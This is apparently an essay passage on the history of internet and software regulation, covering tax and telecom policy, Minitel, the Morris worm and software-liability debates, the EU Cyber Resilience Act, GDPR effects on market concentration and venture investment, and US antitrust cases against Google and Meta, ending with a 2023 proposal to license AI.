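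The act did not make online shopping tax-free, though people often say it did. In 1992 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about a mail-order company, that a state could not make a seller collect sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. Buyers were supposed to pay the tax themselves, but few did. The economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 2000 that collecting existing sales taxes online might cut the number of online buyers by as much as 24%. Online shops had an advantage over local shops, but it came mainly from the 1992 ruling. The court overturned that ruling in 2018.

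By then Amazon, which had fought for years to avoid collecting the tax, had changed sides. It was building warehouses in many states and would have to collect the tax there anyway. In 2013 it backed a national bill that would make other online sellers collect it too. eBay opposed the bill on behalf of its small sellers.

The timing limits how much credit the 1997 policy deserves. Oxman reports that the number of computers on the internet rose from 1.3 million in 1993 to more than 16 million four years later, and the Framework came too late to affect that growth. The tax act's direct benefit was also modest, since a 5% tax on a $20 monthly subscription is a dollar. The policy did spare online businesses from dealing with thousands of local tax authorities, each with its own rules. It also had some influence abroad. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs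 duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing the agreement for more than 25 years. The policy may have discouraged other restrictions too, but there is no way to count them.

### France, Britain and Sweden

France had a successful online service long before the United States did. The 1978 report by Nora and Minc that forecast job losses in banks also urged the country to build its own computer networks. In the early 1980s the state telephone administration began giving people a free terminal, the Minitel, in place of a printed directory. Users could look up train times, shop and chat, and the charges appeared on their telephone bills. By the mid-1990s the system had more than six million terminals and over 20,000 services.

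Private firms ran most of the services, but the state ran the network and the billing. Newspapers were afraid of losing their advertising, so at first only registered publishers could sell through the billing system. Entrepreneurs got round this by starting newspapers that they did not intend many people to read. The restriction did not last. The terminals remained slow and displayed little besides text, and the network did not extend beyond France. In 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel might hold back newer services. France Télécom closed it in 2012.

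The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, publishes estimates of how many people used the internet:

| Share of population using the internet | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 46% | 90% |
| United States | 43% | 72% |
| Britain | 27% | 85% |
| France | 14% | 77% |

The figures for 2000 fit the idea that American policy gave the United States a head start over France and Britain. France lagged partly because of Minitel, but also because fewer French homes had computers and most websites were in English. In Britain, people paid by the minute for local calls, even when their internet provider charged a flat fee. That changed after the regulator ordered British Telecom in 2000 to sell rival providers flat-rate access.

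Sweden required permits for sensitive computer files until 1998, yet in 2000 its people used the internet slightly more than Americans did. The permit requirement was often ignored, and Sweden had other advantages, including a tax break for home computers. Still, a country could evidently have the kind of privacy law America lacked and get its people online.

By 2010 France had passed the United States, probably in part because it had adopted an American rule. The US act of 1996 required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. France introduced a similar requirement a few years later, and from 2002 a new company called Free used France Télécom's lines to sell fast internet access for about €30 a month.

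The policy faded in the United States. The FCC took more than 100 actions to carry out the 1996 act, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), but "scale won" and much of the old AT&T reunited through mergers. Many of the new local competitors went bankrupt after 2000. The FCC had also declined in 1999 to regulate internet access over cable television lines, because the business was young. Between 2002 and 2005 it decided that broadband over cable and telephone lines was an "information service", the new name for an enhanced service, a category that had protected small firms from telephone regulation. Owners of the lines then no longer had to share them with rival internet providers.

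Economists disagree about whether this was a mistake. Line-sharing lowers prices, but it can give owners less reason to build better lines, and the United States had more competition from cable companies than France did. These decisions left customers with far fewer providers to choose from than in the dial-up years.

### Whom a rule binds

The rules on AT&T restricted a company that already had the network and the customers, and placed no burden on someone starting an internet provider in 1995. The long-distance companies' petition would instead have left established firms as they were and made newcomers ask permission. Both count as regulation, which is why there is real evidence for both the claim that the internet grew because nobody regulated it and the claim that it grew because of regulation.

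Rules on newcomers are not always harmful. Part 68 applied to anyone who made a modem, and the FCC's radio noise rule applied to anyone who made a home computer. Each rule set a technical standard that a maker could test for, and a product that met it could go on sale. Under AT&T's old terms, whether a device was allowed had depended on who supplied it.

Rules on incumbents can fail as well. Free patents did not help rivals sell telephone equipment while AT&T still chose what its local companies bought. Such rules are also slow. The breakup of AT&T came 35 years after the first lawsuit, and Part 68 came seven years after the Carterfone decision. A regulator also has to notice when a newcomer has become an incumbent. Sales tax rules favoured Amazon when it was a newcomer, but it was an incumbent by the time it asked Congress to change them.

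## Software security warnings that brought no rules

Part 68 required anyone selling a modem in the United States to show that it wouldn't harm the telephone network. There was no similar requirement for the software on the connected computer, although experts had been warning since the 1960s that networked computers were easy to break into. The warnings were right, but no major government made software companies responsible for the general security of their products until the European Union did in 2024.

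### What experts knew before the internet

Willis Ware, the Rand engineer who later chaired the committee that rejected licences for databases, gave an early public warning in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967). He listed wiretapping, eavesdropping and the theft of files among the dangers of shared computers, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might take an interest in a computer network.

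That October the Pentagon's research agency set up a task force under Ware to work out how to protect classified information on such machines. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, reported the task force's view that nobody yet knew how to secure a computer that people without clearance could reach over unprotected lines. The Defense Science Board, which oversaw the work, acknowledged that everything in the report could be found in a good technical library, but worried that readers would take it for official policy. Ware (2000) recalled that the report stayed classified for nine years. Rand reissued it publicly in 1979.

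Ware also proposed rules. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (1970), he argued that the operator of a data bank might not know or care what its customers did with personal files, and that no trade body existed to police them. He wrote that government regulation might be necessary and that people should work out the safeguards before data banks spread.

### The worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to count the machines on the internet, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested. But each infected machine could pick up many copies, which used so much computing time that the machine became extremely slow.

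GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) describes four ways the worm spread. Sendmail, a program that delivered email, had a debugging feature that let a remote user send it commands. Fingerd, which gave out details such as a user's telephone extension, didn't check the length of requests, so an overlong one could overwrite part of the computer's memory with the worm's instructions (a buffer overflow). The worm also guessed passwords, and an earlier study had found that up to 30% could be guessed from the account name and a couple of variations. Once inside one machine, it could enter others set to accept that machine's users without a password.

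Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers, a tenth of the 60,000 or so then connected. Someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated that 10% of its machines were infected, and others applied that share to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected, or 2% to 5%. Bommasani and colleagues give 5% to 10%.

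The same researcher estimated that the worm caused losses of $100,000 to $10 million. The bottom of that range is too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that it could have with a few changes.

Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs for both software flaws within about a day. More than a month later, several manufacturers reportedly still hadn't supplied repairs to their customers. One manufacturer explained that a single repair meant preparing about 12 patches for its various machines and checking that none introduced a new flaw. Over the following weeks, intruders broke into more sites through another known flaw. In one case the manufacturer hadn't supplied a patch, and in another the site hadn't installed the patch.

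The Defense Department's research agency set up an emergency response team, and a court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine. GAO recommended forming a group of federal agencies to coordinate internet security, but nobody placed a legal duty on the firms that sold the software.

### The proposals of 1991

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) was the first broad plan for civilian computer security in the United States. Its chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* explained that buyers couldn't judge how secure a product was, so they chose by speed, price and features. A company that added security could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected it as standard. Unix had started with better protection than most commercial systems, but academic programmers added convenient ways to run commands on distant machines, and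 customers wanted these features even though they weakened security.

Poor security also harms people other than the buyer. The council's computing board, CSTB, compared it to pollution, which a factory has little reason to prevent at its own expense. The board suggested that some networks might have to require assurances about a computer's security before letting it connect.

The committee wanted a published set of security principles, a database of incidents, more research, and a private non-profit foundation, ideally chartered by Congress, to run much of this work. It asked manufacturers to ship systems with their security features switched on and urged the government to reconsider its export limits on encryption. It did not propose software licences or compulsory patches.

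### Licences that shifted the losses

The committee's most contentious proposal was about who should pay when software failed. Under the commercial code that 49 states had adopted, a seller of goods normally promises that they are fit for ordinary use. PC software companies almost always disclaimed that promise with words such as "as is". The terms came inside a sealed package, and opening it counted as accepting them. These terms usually limited the customer to a replacement disk, a repair of serious errors or a refund.

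M.A. Mortenson, a construction company, used an estimating program to prepare a bid that came out about $1.95 million too low. The program had a bug that its maker, Timberline, already knew about and had fixed for some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court held that the licence limited Mortenson's damages to what it had paid for the software. Customers without a contract had little more chance of recovering money, because American negligence law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

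The committee saw reasons to leave the licences alone. Liability could raise prices and discourage investment in new companies, and it would be unfair to hold a company responsible for every error, since even careful programmers make them. But large software companies could afford proper testing, and the committee thought the industry was too mature for complete protection from liability. It asked Congress to consider how much of the risk to move from users to sellers. The security principles would have given courts a standard for deciding whether a company had been careless.

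### The hackers in the Senate

On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, told a Senate committee that the internet was badly insecure. They testified under names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. According to the transcript (U.S. Senate, *S. Hrg. 105-609*), the chairman asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable across the country within 30 minutes. Mudge replied that one of them could, by cutting the large networks off from each other, and that working out what had happened would take days.

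CBS News reported that some security experts thought the group's claims might be exaggerated. Nobody has shut down the whole American internet that way. But in 2008 Pakistan's telephone company, trying to block YouTube at home, accidentally announced a false route to other networks and took the site offline in much of the world for about two hours. The National Security Archive (2019) called the chairman's question about foreign governments hiring such hackers prescient.

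Mudge also said that buffer overflows were still extremely common ten years after the worm, and that a first-year programming student could spot them. He blamed the lack of liability and asked senators to hold companies responsible when their products failed. A colleague pointed out that a maker of bicycle locks promised up to $1,000 if a thief defeated its lock, while software companies made no such promise.

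Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who testified first, was less sure. He called liability "a real double-edged sword", because a company might prefer not to learn about its flaws. He also advised Congress to study any security law carefully, and cited the Communications Decency Act as a law that had gone wrong.

Congress imposed no legal duty to make software secure. The year after the hearing, it instead limited lawsuits over computers that might fail at the turn of the millennium. Users were not demanding protection, and the companies that wrote the licences opposed liability. The government was also poorly organised for the job. The NSA had the expertise, but Congress and the White House had confined it mostly to defence systems, while the civilian standards institute had only $2.5 million for computer security in 1990. A later report from the same computing board again suggested more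 liability for software companies. According to eWeek, the report found that the country's ability to cope had "changed for the worse" relative to the threat.

### What the harm came to

One of the best-documented large attacks came in May 2017, when a program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded ransoms. The British government estimated that the attack cost the English health service £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

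NotPetya followed in June. The hackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, and by stealing passwords from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could infect others that were up to date. A White House official put the total damage at $10 billion. FedEx, the drug company Merck, the building materials firm Saint-Gobain and the shipping line Maersk reported losses totalling about $2 billion. Much of the remaining $8 billion is an estimate for organisations that published no figure.

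Annual totals are far less certain. Bommasani and colleagues cite losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, or roughly $260 billion to $1.2 trillion for the American economy of 2024, but one sentence earlier they say that the failure to secure the internet costs the country "millions of dollars annually". The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, less than 0.1% of GDP. That figure leaves out the many victims who never report, but much of it came from scams that better software wouldn't have stopped. The true cost of insecure software could be several times larger or smaller than any of these figures.

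### Could anyone have acted earlier?

Bommasani and colleagues describe the internet's early years as a missed opportunity. They argue that engineers designed its protocols for a small, trusted community, and that the protocols' flaws became locked in as the network grew. They conclude that policymakers should make sure safety is built into frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) at the design stage, before harms appear.

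Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, reviewed a draft for the Internet Governance Project and rejected the idea that there had been an early opportunity to control the internet. "There was no such opportunity," he wrote. The draft seemed to place it around 1975, six years before the Internet Protocol and long before anyone expected the public to use the network. Mueller thinks regulators can anticipate problems for three or four years at most. He also argues that controls would have given telephone companies, authoritarian governments and copyright owners a chance to shape the internet to suit themselves. His example is OSI, a set of government-backed networking standards that lost to the internet's own.

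Mueller is right about 1975. The California study doesn't name a rule that anybody could have written then, and the worm entered through email software, a directory program, weak passwords and trust between neighbouring computers, not through flaws in the Internet Protocol. But he goes too far when he doubts that anyone could have known of the general weaknesses by 1968, because Ware had publicly described several of them in 1967. Some flaws also became hard to remove. WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited an old file-sharing system that Microsoft had kept in Windows for compatibility, much as websites had kept export-grade encryption.

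His objections are much weaker against the 1991 proposals. By then the Internet Protocol was ten years old and the worm had shown the danger. The National Science Foundation closed its own network four years later, so even by Mueller's limit it was not too early to plan for a public internet. The committee also didn't ask the government to design protocols or approve products.

Sinofsky's objection, that a duty to send out updates in 1990 could have made things worse, fits what GAO heard from manufacturers. The 1991 committee also noted that many users ignored patches, and that attackers studied each patch to find the flaw and then looked for unpatched machines. But a manufacturer could switch on a security feature before shipping the product, without needing any updates.

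Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, but left it off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows machines that the firewall would have protected. Microsoft turned the firewall on by default a year later, 13 years after the committee's advice. A rule requiring the firewall to be on by default would probably have prevented a good deal of harm with few drawbacks, though some older programs stopped working properly when it came on.

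A detailed technical standard might have done worse. The obvious model for one was the Defense Department's security criteria, known as the Orange Book. By October 1990 officials had rated only 20 systems, at about five a year, and they often finished a rating after newer technology had replaced the product. Neumann told the Senate in 1998 that the criteria hadn't changed in 10 or 12 years, didn't deal with networks and set a basic level of security that was nowhere near adequate. If Congress had made every company meet them, start-ups would have waited years for approval and users would have gained little.

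The 1991 report was a missed warning, and two of its proposals, secure default settings and a review of liability, look sound in hindsight. The effect of liability itself is harder to guess. It would have given large companies a reason to test their software, but small ones might have struggled to pay for insurance and lawyers. Without liability, software companies of every size did not pay for most of the damage caused by flaws in their products, and customers got cheaper software and faster releases in return.

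### Microsoft changes course

Customers eventually put some pressure on Microsoft. After two worms, Code Red and Nimda, attacked its web server software in 2001, the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to consider switching to a rival product. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees in a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing" to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for several weeks, trained about 8,500 people and searched its existing code for flaws.

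By Microsoft's own count, it issued 62 serious security bulletins for Windows 2000 in the product's first year, and 24 for Windows Server 2003 in the same span. Researchers may have searched one product harder than the other, but the drop is large. No law required the change, but it came more than a decade after the committee's report and from a company rich enough to pay for it.

### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

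In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress didn't act. The European Union did pass a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024. It covers most software and connected devices sold in Europe. Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable flaws, make the default settings secure, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

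Under the European Commission's timetable, the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre confirms that reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The duty covers products already on sale, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, but that nobody has to search old products for flaws. The duty is less than three months old, so there is little evidence yet of its effects.

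Small firms must meet the same security requirements as large ones, so part of the cost of complying will be the same whatever a firm's size. The act lowers the cost somewhat for small firms by letting them file simpler paperwork and pay lower fees for outside assessments. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, and only certain kinds, such as firewalls, may need an outside check. Firms with fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

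The European Commission's 2022 draft of the Cyber Resilience Act alarmed foundations that support open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Volunteers might have faced a manufacturer's duties for code they gave away. The final act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations that support projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy, and face no fines. A company that builds free code into a product it sells must check that code and take responsibility for the finished product.

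The act doesn't settle who pays after an attack. A separate European directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects, including some security flaws, even if they weren't careless. Licence terms can't remove that liability. The directive covers injuries, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data files, but not business losses like those Merck and Maersk suffered, so contracts will still largely decide who bears those.

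## Privacy rules, their absence, and market concentration

It is too early to tell whether the Cyber Resilience Act will protect large software firms from smaller competitors, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, is old enough to judge. It passed in 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018, and economists have spent years studying whether it entrenched the biggest companies.

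The GDPR covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the European Union, including foreign ones that target Europeans. Unlike Sweden's 1973 act, it doesn't require a permit, but an organisation needs a legal ground for using the data, such as consent. The organisation must also state its purpose in advance, collect no more than it needs, and let people see, correct and delete their records. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

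### What websites did in 2018

Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. When somebody opens a page, their browser contacts each vendor, often passing on a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded these contacts to list the vendors on each of more than 27,000 leading websites, which they visited repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that made them look like French users.

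They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares. Ten firms with 10% each score 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000.

| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24.1% | −6.3% |
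| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Google and Facebook accounted for all of the initial rise. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time. By the study's figures, the average site cut about 5% of its connections to Google and more than 18% of its connections to companies other than Google and Facebook.

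This mechanism differs from the fixed cost of compliance because the vendors' customers made the choice. A website can be liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it may prefer a large vendor that looks safer or works better. Concentration rose by the same 25 points at sites that used a consent tool and at sites that didn't, which is evidence against another explanation economists had suggested, that people would consent more readily to companies they knew.

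The effect mostly disappeared within months. Vendor use had already been growing by about 6% a year, so some of the reduction may have lasted but been hidden by that growth. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have brought vendors back once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. The gain in privacy and the gain to Google both shrank, so the study can't show how strict enforcement of the GDPR would have affected either.

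Later work is inconclusive. The economist Alessandro Acquisti said at a conference that the effect on concentration seemed to be short-lived, according to *Event “GDPR: What Economic Impact?”* (2025) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which enforces the GDPR. Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies in the EU between 2015 and 2020. The law applied for less than half of that period, so other causes may have contributed.

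### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It estimates that about a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%.

The loss of new apps matters because developers can't predict which will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The paper estimates that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any value they placed on privacy.

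Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed outdated apps from its store for the first time in ten years, after announcing in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, continuing an earlier decline.

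The comparison with Apple is imperfect because Apple charges developers $99 a year, so its store had probably already lost the neglected apps that a new cost would drive out of Google's. The timing of Google's clean-up is harder to dismiss. Martin and von Grafenstein side with the critics in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review published in February 2026.

Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers is better evidence, because Google's clean-up can't explain the answers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business. Even so, the GDPR probably ended far fewer than a third of all apps, and many of those may have had few users.

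### Money for new firms

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied investment in technology start-ups from January 2014 to April 2019. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. For start-ups that relied heavily on data, the number fell by 31%.

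The proposed explanation is uncertainty as much as cost. Investors couldn't tell which products would comply, and start-ups often depended on platforms such as Google and Facebook, which announced their own plans only around the deadline. In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jia, Jin and colleagues found that American investors had pulled back most. The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in American start-ups. The fall for European investors was 13%, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to invest alongside a European firm that led the deal.

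The trade publication PPC Land reports that the reduction in deals involving American investors shrank from 26% in the first ten months to about 15% by the end of 2019. In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use less. They found a 19% relative decline in European deals that involved American but no European investors.

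All these figures are relative. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated, and they doubt that the GDPR explains much of that gap. The revised study only partly avoids this problem, because an AI boom would also favour industries that use a lot of data. But the drop came when the law took effect and hit young firms hardest, as the uncertainty explanation predicts. Nobody has measured whether any of the start-ups that went unfunded would have become a serious rival to Google or Facebook.

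Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find that the GDPR had done little harm to innovation, but changed their minds. The effects researchers have measured are mostly small, however. In German firms, sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9% while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%, and the shift came mainly from smaller and younger firms and from services. Bitkom, a trade association, reports much worse results from its own surveys. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025) cites a study that found that EU technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not fall.

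### Advertising and children's videos

A 2002 European directive restricted online tracking before the GDPR did. In 2011 Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker used it to estimate how much tracking helped advertisers. They had data on 9,596 banner advertising campaigns that were shown to people at random, and 3.3 million survey answers about whether people intended to buy the product. After European countries adopted the rules, banners there became about 65% less effective at raising people's intention to buy, relative to banners elsewhere.

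The loss was largest on sites with general content, such as news. A travel site can show hotel advertisements without knowing anything about its visitors, but a news site's content gives fewer clues about what its readers might buy. The study measured intentions to buy, not sales, and it didn't measure market concentration. It suggests that such rules favour websites with specialised audiences, or companies that already know a lot about their users.

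The United States has had a strict privacy law for children since 1998. It requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle allegations that they had broken the law. Inside Privacy reports that YouTube had told toy brands it was the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11, while telling video makers that it had no users under 13. From January 2020 YouTube limited personalised advertising and features such as subscriber notifications on videos made for children.

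*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared children's channels with other channels among 5,066 top American YouTube channels. Makers of children's videos produced 13% less, the share of original content fell by 11%, and views of their channels fell by 20%. Production and viewing both became more concentrated among the top children's channels, probably because YouTube had become worse at matching children with videos that were new to them.

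This concentration was among people who make videos, and it doesn't show that YouTube gained on other platforms. Some parents would also count less viewing as a benefit. The study can't separate the effects of the law from those of the settlement, which went beyond the law in some respects, according to Collins in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*. Mondaq describes a later $10 million settlement with Disney over children's videos that the company had allegedly mislabelled.

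### What people got in return

None of these studies measures the value of the privacy that people gained, so none can show that a rule did more harm than good. One piece of evidence on the gain is a count, cited by Martin and von Grafenstein, of the cookies that European news sites gave European visitors. The average fell from about 87 to 32 when the GDPR took effect, then rose to 58, a third below the starting point.

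People also refuse many requests for their data when a company asks clearly. When one well-known company asked its customers for consent again because of the GDPR, the share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 4.7% agreed to location tracking and 3.5% to sharing their data with other companies. On most websites, though, only 5% to 15% of visitors refuse tracking, partly because designers make it easier to accept than to refuse.

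The value of privacy is harder to price. CNIL's paper cites a 2021 estimate that British consumers would value more control over their data at £1.1 billion a year, or about £20 per adult. That figure relies on what people say, and many who say they care about privacy still accept tracking.

CNIL's *Cybersecurity* (2025) estimates that the GDPR has prevented €585 million to €1.4 billion in identity theft losses across the EU since 2018. The law requires companies to tell people about serious leaks of their data, and the estimate is based on research suggesting that such notices reduce identity theft by 2.5% to 6.1%. Even the upper figure averages about €200 million a year, while PPC Land cites an estimate that European companies spend €16 billion a year on compliance.

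CNIL stresses that its figure covers only one duty and one type of crime, so the comparison understates the benefits. But this benefit doesn't require the rest of the GDPR, since every American state also requires companies to notify people of leaks.

### Without a general privacy law

In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, concluded by three votes to two that the self-regulation President Clinton had favoured in his 1997 policy had failed to protect privacy. The commission had checked whether websites told visitors what data they collected, gave them a choice about its use, let them see it and kept it secure. Only 20% of a random sample of busy sites did all four, even in part. The commission asked Congress to require these practices by law. They resembled the code that the American advisory committee had proposed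 in 1973. A new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request in 2001, and Congress never passed such a law.

Data collection grew with few legal limits. In 2008 Google bought DoubleClick, which placed advertisements across the web and recorded who saw them, for $3.1 billion. Google kept DoubleClick's browsing records apart from its own users' names until 2016, when it changed its privacy policy so that it could combine them. Companies that trade in personal data also expanded, and the FTC reported in 2014 that one had 3,000 categories of information on nearly every American consumer.

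The FTC could still punish a company for deceiving people. It fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, after an app harvested data on as many as 87 million users for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the case rested largely on Facebook breaking an earlier settlement with the agency. A company that made no promises about privacy faced much less risk.

Markets became concentrated in the same years. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame the lack of rules for both the concentration and the surveillance. Their opinion piece asserts the connection without measuring it, and the court cases against Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, point mainly to other causes.

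### Google and Meta in court

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google's share of American searches had risen from 80% in 2009 to almost 90% in 2020. In 2021 alone, it paid companies such as Apple $26.3 billion to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Google's size added to its advantage, because search engines improve by using data on which results people click, so the engine with the most users improves fastest and attracts more users.

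In September 2025 Judge Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. Google appealed in January 2026, arguing among other things that the order would endanger users' privacy, and the government appealed in February. Privacy and competition conflict here even without a privacy law, because the data that would help rivals are records of what people searched for.

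In its case against Meta, the FTC argued that the company had bought its rivals to protect a monopoly. Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. Social networks are prone to concentration because of network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people join. Someone who prefers a new network has little reason to move while their friends remain on the old one.

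In November 2025 another judge, James Boasberg, ruled against the FTC because it had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. By then, posts from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They mostly watched videos recommended by software, as they did on TikTok and YouTube, so having friends on Meta's services kept fewer of them there. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

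TikTok shows that a newcomer could still break into a concentrated market, but an ordinary start-up would have found it much harder. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was already a large company in China and spent heavily on advertising, some of it on Facebook.

### What the rules added

The largest companies were already dominant when the GDPR took effect. Johnson and colleagues put the concentration index for companies that count website visitors at 4,116 before the law, when merger guidelines treated a market above 2,500 as highly concentrated. The index rose to 4,355 in the first week and returned to about its starting point by the end of the year. For social media vendors, it rose from 4,251 to 4,412, then fell slightly below where it began. The increase lasted longer for advertising vendors, but their index stayed below 450 throughout because most sites use several of them.

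The 98.9% figure for Google's advertising platform also reflects dominance that predated the GDPR. In April 2025 a third federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised some of the tools that websites use to sell advertising space, partly by tying one tool to another. Google had acquired a major part of that business by buying DoubleClick. The GDPR gave websites another reason to choose Google.

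Comparing Europe with the United States does not cleanly show how privacy rules affect market concentration, because Europe had a general privacy law from 1995 and the same American companies dominate both markets. The comparison does suggest that weakly enforced privacy rules neither caused nor prevented the concentration. The stronger argument against the GDPR is that it may have left Europe with fewer challengers to those companies, and the evidence for that comes from venture capital.

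When governments don't regulate privacy, powerful companies may also set their own rules. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused and gained privacy without any new law. But in March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million, partly because the system made consent harder to obtain for other companies' apps than for Apple's own.

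### Making privacy rules easier on small firms

The simplest remedy is a size threshold. California's privacy law exempts most firms with revenue below about $25 million, but not those that handle data on at least 100,000 people or earn half their revenue from selling data. Europe's Digital Markets Act instead puts extra duties on the largest platforms, which, for example, may not combine personal data from different services unless the user agrees.

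A threshold reduces compliance costs but leaves two of the other mechanisms in place. Websites dropped small vendors partly to avoid legal risk, and exempting the vendors wouldn't remove the websites' own liability. A small firm that buys data also suffers if its suppliers have to stop selling it. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study of voice-recognition firms after California passed its law, in which companies with plenty of their own customer data did better than those without. According to CNIL's conference summary, the economist Jean Tirole has argued that standardising the rules and helping small firms meet them is better than exempting them.

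The GDPR allows official certificates and codes of conduct, which a little-known vendor could use to show customers that it complies. But Martin and von Grafenstein report that data protection authorities made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone has used them.

The European Commission has proposed lighter rules twice. In May 2025 it suggested exempting firms with fewer than 750 employees from most record-keeping. The Digital Omnibus, proposed that November, would narrow the definition of personal data and move the rules on cookies into the GDPR, among other changes. Martin supports going further and reducing the limits on collecting and sharing data. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the main problem is legal uncertainty, which national authorities have made worse, and would require certificates for some kinds of tracking.

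Von Grafenstein has the better argument on competition. Loosening limits on data would help the companies that already have the most data at least as much as it would help their rivals. A certificate that any vendor could earn at reasonable cost would most help vendors that websites don't already know and trust.

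## How far the comparison holds for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for much stricter regulation than a certificate for data vendors. He proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, and that could revoke those licences. He also told senators that the rules shouldn't slow down start-ups or open-source projects working on a smaller scale.

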